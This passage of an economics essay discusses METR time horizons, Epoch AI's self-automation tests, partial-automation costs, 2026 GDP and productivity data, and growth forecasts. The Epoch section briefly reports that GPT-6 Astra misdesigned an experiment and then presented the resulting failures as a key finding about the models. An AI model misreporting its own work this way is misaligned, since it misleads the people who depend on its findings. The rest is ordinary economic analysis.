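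If that pace continued, AI would complete tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, by autumn 2028. METR (2026) reports a longer doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that pace AI would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. If the 3.6-month doubling continued, a 2.3-fold error would shift the dates above by only about four months.

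### Why a time horizon is not an automation share

A long time horizon shows that AI could do certain tasks, but not that firms have automated them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its test tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human completion times also come from people new to a project, who take longer than the employee who would normally do the work.

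A 50 per cent success rate also averages over large differences between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could safely hand over the tasks at which the model always succeeds if it could identify them in advance.

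AI does worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI's abilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for training.

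Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of just over five doublings. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would lag by only about a year and a half, which would make little difference to growth in 2035. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but slower progress on real work would matter far more than a fixed delay.

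### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

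Newer models were given the test in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but none of the six models met the employee standard.

An average score of 80 per cent is compatible with almost any automation share, β. If AI meets 80 per cent of the requirements on each of ten tasks, somebody has to check and repair all ten, and β is zero. If it meets every requirement on eight tasks and none on the other two, β can be 0.8. Progress in the first case would also look sudden, because a modest improvement could make all ten tasks ready to hand over to AI at about the same time.

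Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step. In Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI an even chance of doing each of three harder tasks by a certain date: building an interactive website for an economic model by late 2027, publishing a finished article on two websites by mid-2028, and writing a good article, with two rounds of comments, by about the start of 2029.

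Ho expects to still have a job after those dates because the work will change. For example, if AI learns to prepare better questions for Epoch's podcast, the hard part will be asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

### How much work AI does now

No agency measures β. The best available estimate of AI's part in it comes from Korinek and colleagues, whose scenarios start by assuming that AI was involved in 1.4 per cent of American work in mid-2026. Even if AI did all of that work alone, it had taken over an average of only 0.4 per cent of human work a year since ChatGPT's release about three and a half years earlier. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines of all kinds have taken over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. AI was therefore still a small part of automation in mid-2026, although the average would not show a recent acceleration.

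Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that automating only part of a task is often cheapest for a firm in the long run, even when AI could do the whole task. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm therefore stops paying for accuracy when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves.

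Suppose people charge $100 to do a task, and AI accurate enough to do half of it costs $2. Each time a firm halves the share of the task left to people, the cost of the AI doubles.

| Part of the task left to people | Total cost | Total cost if AI becomes 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100 | $100 |
| 50% | $52 | $50 |
| 10% | $20 | $10 |
| 5% | $25 | $5 |
| 1% | $101 | $2 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10 |

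At first, the firm spends least by leaving 10 per cent of the task to people. Automating 99 per cent would cost slightly more than using no AI at all. When AI becomes 100 times cheaper, partial automation is still the cheapest option, but it leaves only 1 per cent of the task to people.

Li and colleagues apply their model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products, using a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate the work has to be. They find that automation would save individual firms money for only about 11 per cent of the labour, measured by pay. That figure rises sharply if all firms that do the same task use one system and split the cost of developing it. Firms that adopt AI then usually automate most of the task.

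The argument is persuasive against the idea that machines will soon do everything, but it is weak evidence for slow growth. In the example, the part left to people halves whenever AI becomes four times cheaper or wages rise fourfold. If either change happened quickly, the human share of tasks would shrink towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti's simulations show that growth can still become very fast under those conditions. Li and colleagues' cost estimates also come from training existing vision models further for particular tasks. When an AI developer improves a general model, its customers get the extra accuracy without each paying to develop it.

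### Growth and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.4 per cent. Quarterly rates swing widely. In 2025, growth was 0.1 per cent in the first quarter, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the fourth, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

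Productivity, or output per hour, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the same quarter and by 2.4 per cent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. The first estimate for the quarter, published just over a month earlier, was 3.6 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous twelve years and close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

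AI can raise GDP when companies build data centres and again when people use AI to produce more. Construction counts towards GDP as it happens, even if the data centre later proves useless. Investment in computing was about 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026. If it rose by half in a year, it would add 0.7 percentage points to growth, minus any of the increase spent on imported chips, because GDP excludes imports. To add 0.7 points every year for a decade, computing investment would have to reach about 8 per cent of GDP.

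People who disagree about whether AI shows up in economic data are often talking about different effects, such as investment and productivity. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, credits AI investment and consumer spending with much of the economy's momentum. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, written before the third-quarter figures came out, says AI has had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics and that growth would look even flatter without data centres. Messer, who runs an AI company, expects the gains to appear within five to eight years. Both could be right, since a building boom raises spending long before it raises productivity.

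The productivity gain from AI so far is roughly the share of work that uses it, multiplied by the cost saving on that work and by workers' share of income. With the range of cost savings in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, using AI in 1.4 per cent of work would have raised productivity by a total of 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Over three and a half years, that is at most 0.2 percentage points a year. This is too little to explain most of the improvement since 2019, and statisticians measure that improvement from almost three years before ChatGPT appeared.

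AI would have to take on another 2 to 6 per cent of all work in a single year to add one percentage point to productivity growth. Official figures may miss some of the benefit while firms are reorganising, as the J-curve predicts. But without a matching jump in AI use, the third-quarter jump in productivity is weak evidence of an AI-driven boom. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, so the gains came from elsewhere. This is consistent with AI's concentration in office work, but also with many other explanations.

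### Two forecasts from one formula

In 2024 Acemoglu, and Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, used the same formula to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their assumptions side by side. The formula multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = exposed share × share worth automating × cost saving × labour share

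| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The tenfold difference is the product of several smaller ones. Compared with Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel think that AI could affect three times as much of the economy, that about twice as large a share of that work is worth automating, and that AI saves about one and a half times as much on it. Using their figure of 60 per cent for the share of the economy AI could affect, but keeping Acemoglu's other numbers, gives a forecast gain of 0.2 points a year.

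Both sets of inputs date from 2024 and may be too low for the AI of late 2026. With Korinek and colleagues' extreme inputs, a version of the formula gives 2.1 points a year. But the formula itself rules out explosive growth over a decade. Even if every task were automated and the cost fell to zero, a labour share of 57 per cent would limit the total gain to 57 per cent, or 4.6 per cent a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out faster research, the extra machines that higher output pays for, and the much larger gains from automating the last few tasks. It is a reasonable way to estimate what AI will add if AI remains an ordinary technology, but it can't test whether AI will remain one.

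Ten years of growth at 2 per cent would make the economy 22 per cent larger. Acemoglu's estimate raises that to 23 per cent and Aghion and Bunel's to 30 per cent, before counting any extra investment. The annual growth of 4 to 5 per cent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable would make the economy about 55 per cent larger, and Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent would make it between 2.6 and 4 times as large. Moll and Imas cite the economist Tom Cunningham's collection of such forecasts for 2025 to 2035 as evidence that AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth.

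Moll and Imas mainly attribute these predictions to people extrapolating from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. A developer whose team doubled its output in a year can easily forget that most people don't write software. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth theory. Outsiders can make the opposite mistake. GDP averages a few industries that are changing very fast with many that are hardly changing, so an economist who looks at it may notice an acceleration only after it has spread.

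Moll's bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent runs until the end of 2033. If growth is 2 per cent in 2027 and rises by the same proportion every year, the growth rate would have to increase by 40 per cent a year to reach 15 per cent in 2033. It would be 2.8 per cent in 2028, 5.5 per cent in 2030 and 10.7 per cent in 2032. If growth is still below 3 per cent in 2030, Moll's opponents can win only if it then accelerates much more abruptly than on this path.

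### What would favour each view

The pace of automation is the most useful indicator, because it should change before growth does. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, growth of about 10 per cent requires machines to take over almost 7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. For growth of about 20 per cent, they must take over 13 per cent. The next table combines these figures with Korinek and colleagues' scenarios and the growth path for the bet. The table's thresholds are rough, and results between them would not settle the question.

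| What to watch | Favours slow growth | Favours an early burst |
|---|---|---|
| Share of today's human work done with AI at the start of 2030 | 4% or less | 30% or more |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year around 2030 | About 2% | 7% or more |
| Growth in US output per person in 2029 and 2030 | Below 3% in both years | Above 5% in both, without a preceding recession |
| Robots in 2030 | Mostly in factories and trials | Cheaper than electricians or cleaners at ordinary jobs |

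These measures can't by themselves show whether partial automation is enough for explosive growth, because that depends on how output responds to automation. In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP would be more than 40 per cent above its previous trend if AI did 30 per cent of today's human work by 2030 and displaced workers found new jobs. If GDP were less than 10 per cent above trend two or three years after AI reached that share, bottlenecks or slow reorganisation would be holding output back much more than in the model. That would support the view that growth explodes only when machines do nearly everything. Growth of 20 per cent a year for several years while people still did a quarter of all tasks would refute that view.

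The labour share might later help distinguish the two views. It fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but a fall at this stage fits both partial and full automation. If the share recovered in the 2030s while AI kept getting cheaper, tasks that only people can do would probably be limiting output. If it dropped below about 40 per cent by 2035 and wages stopped rising even as output accelerated, machines would probably be taking over those tasks too.
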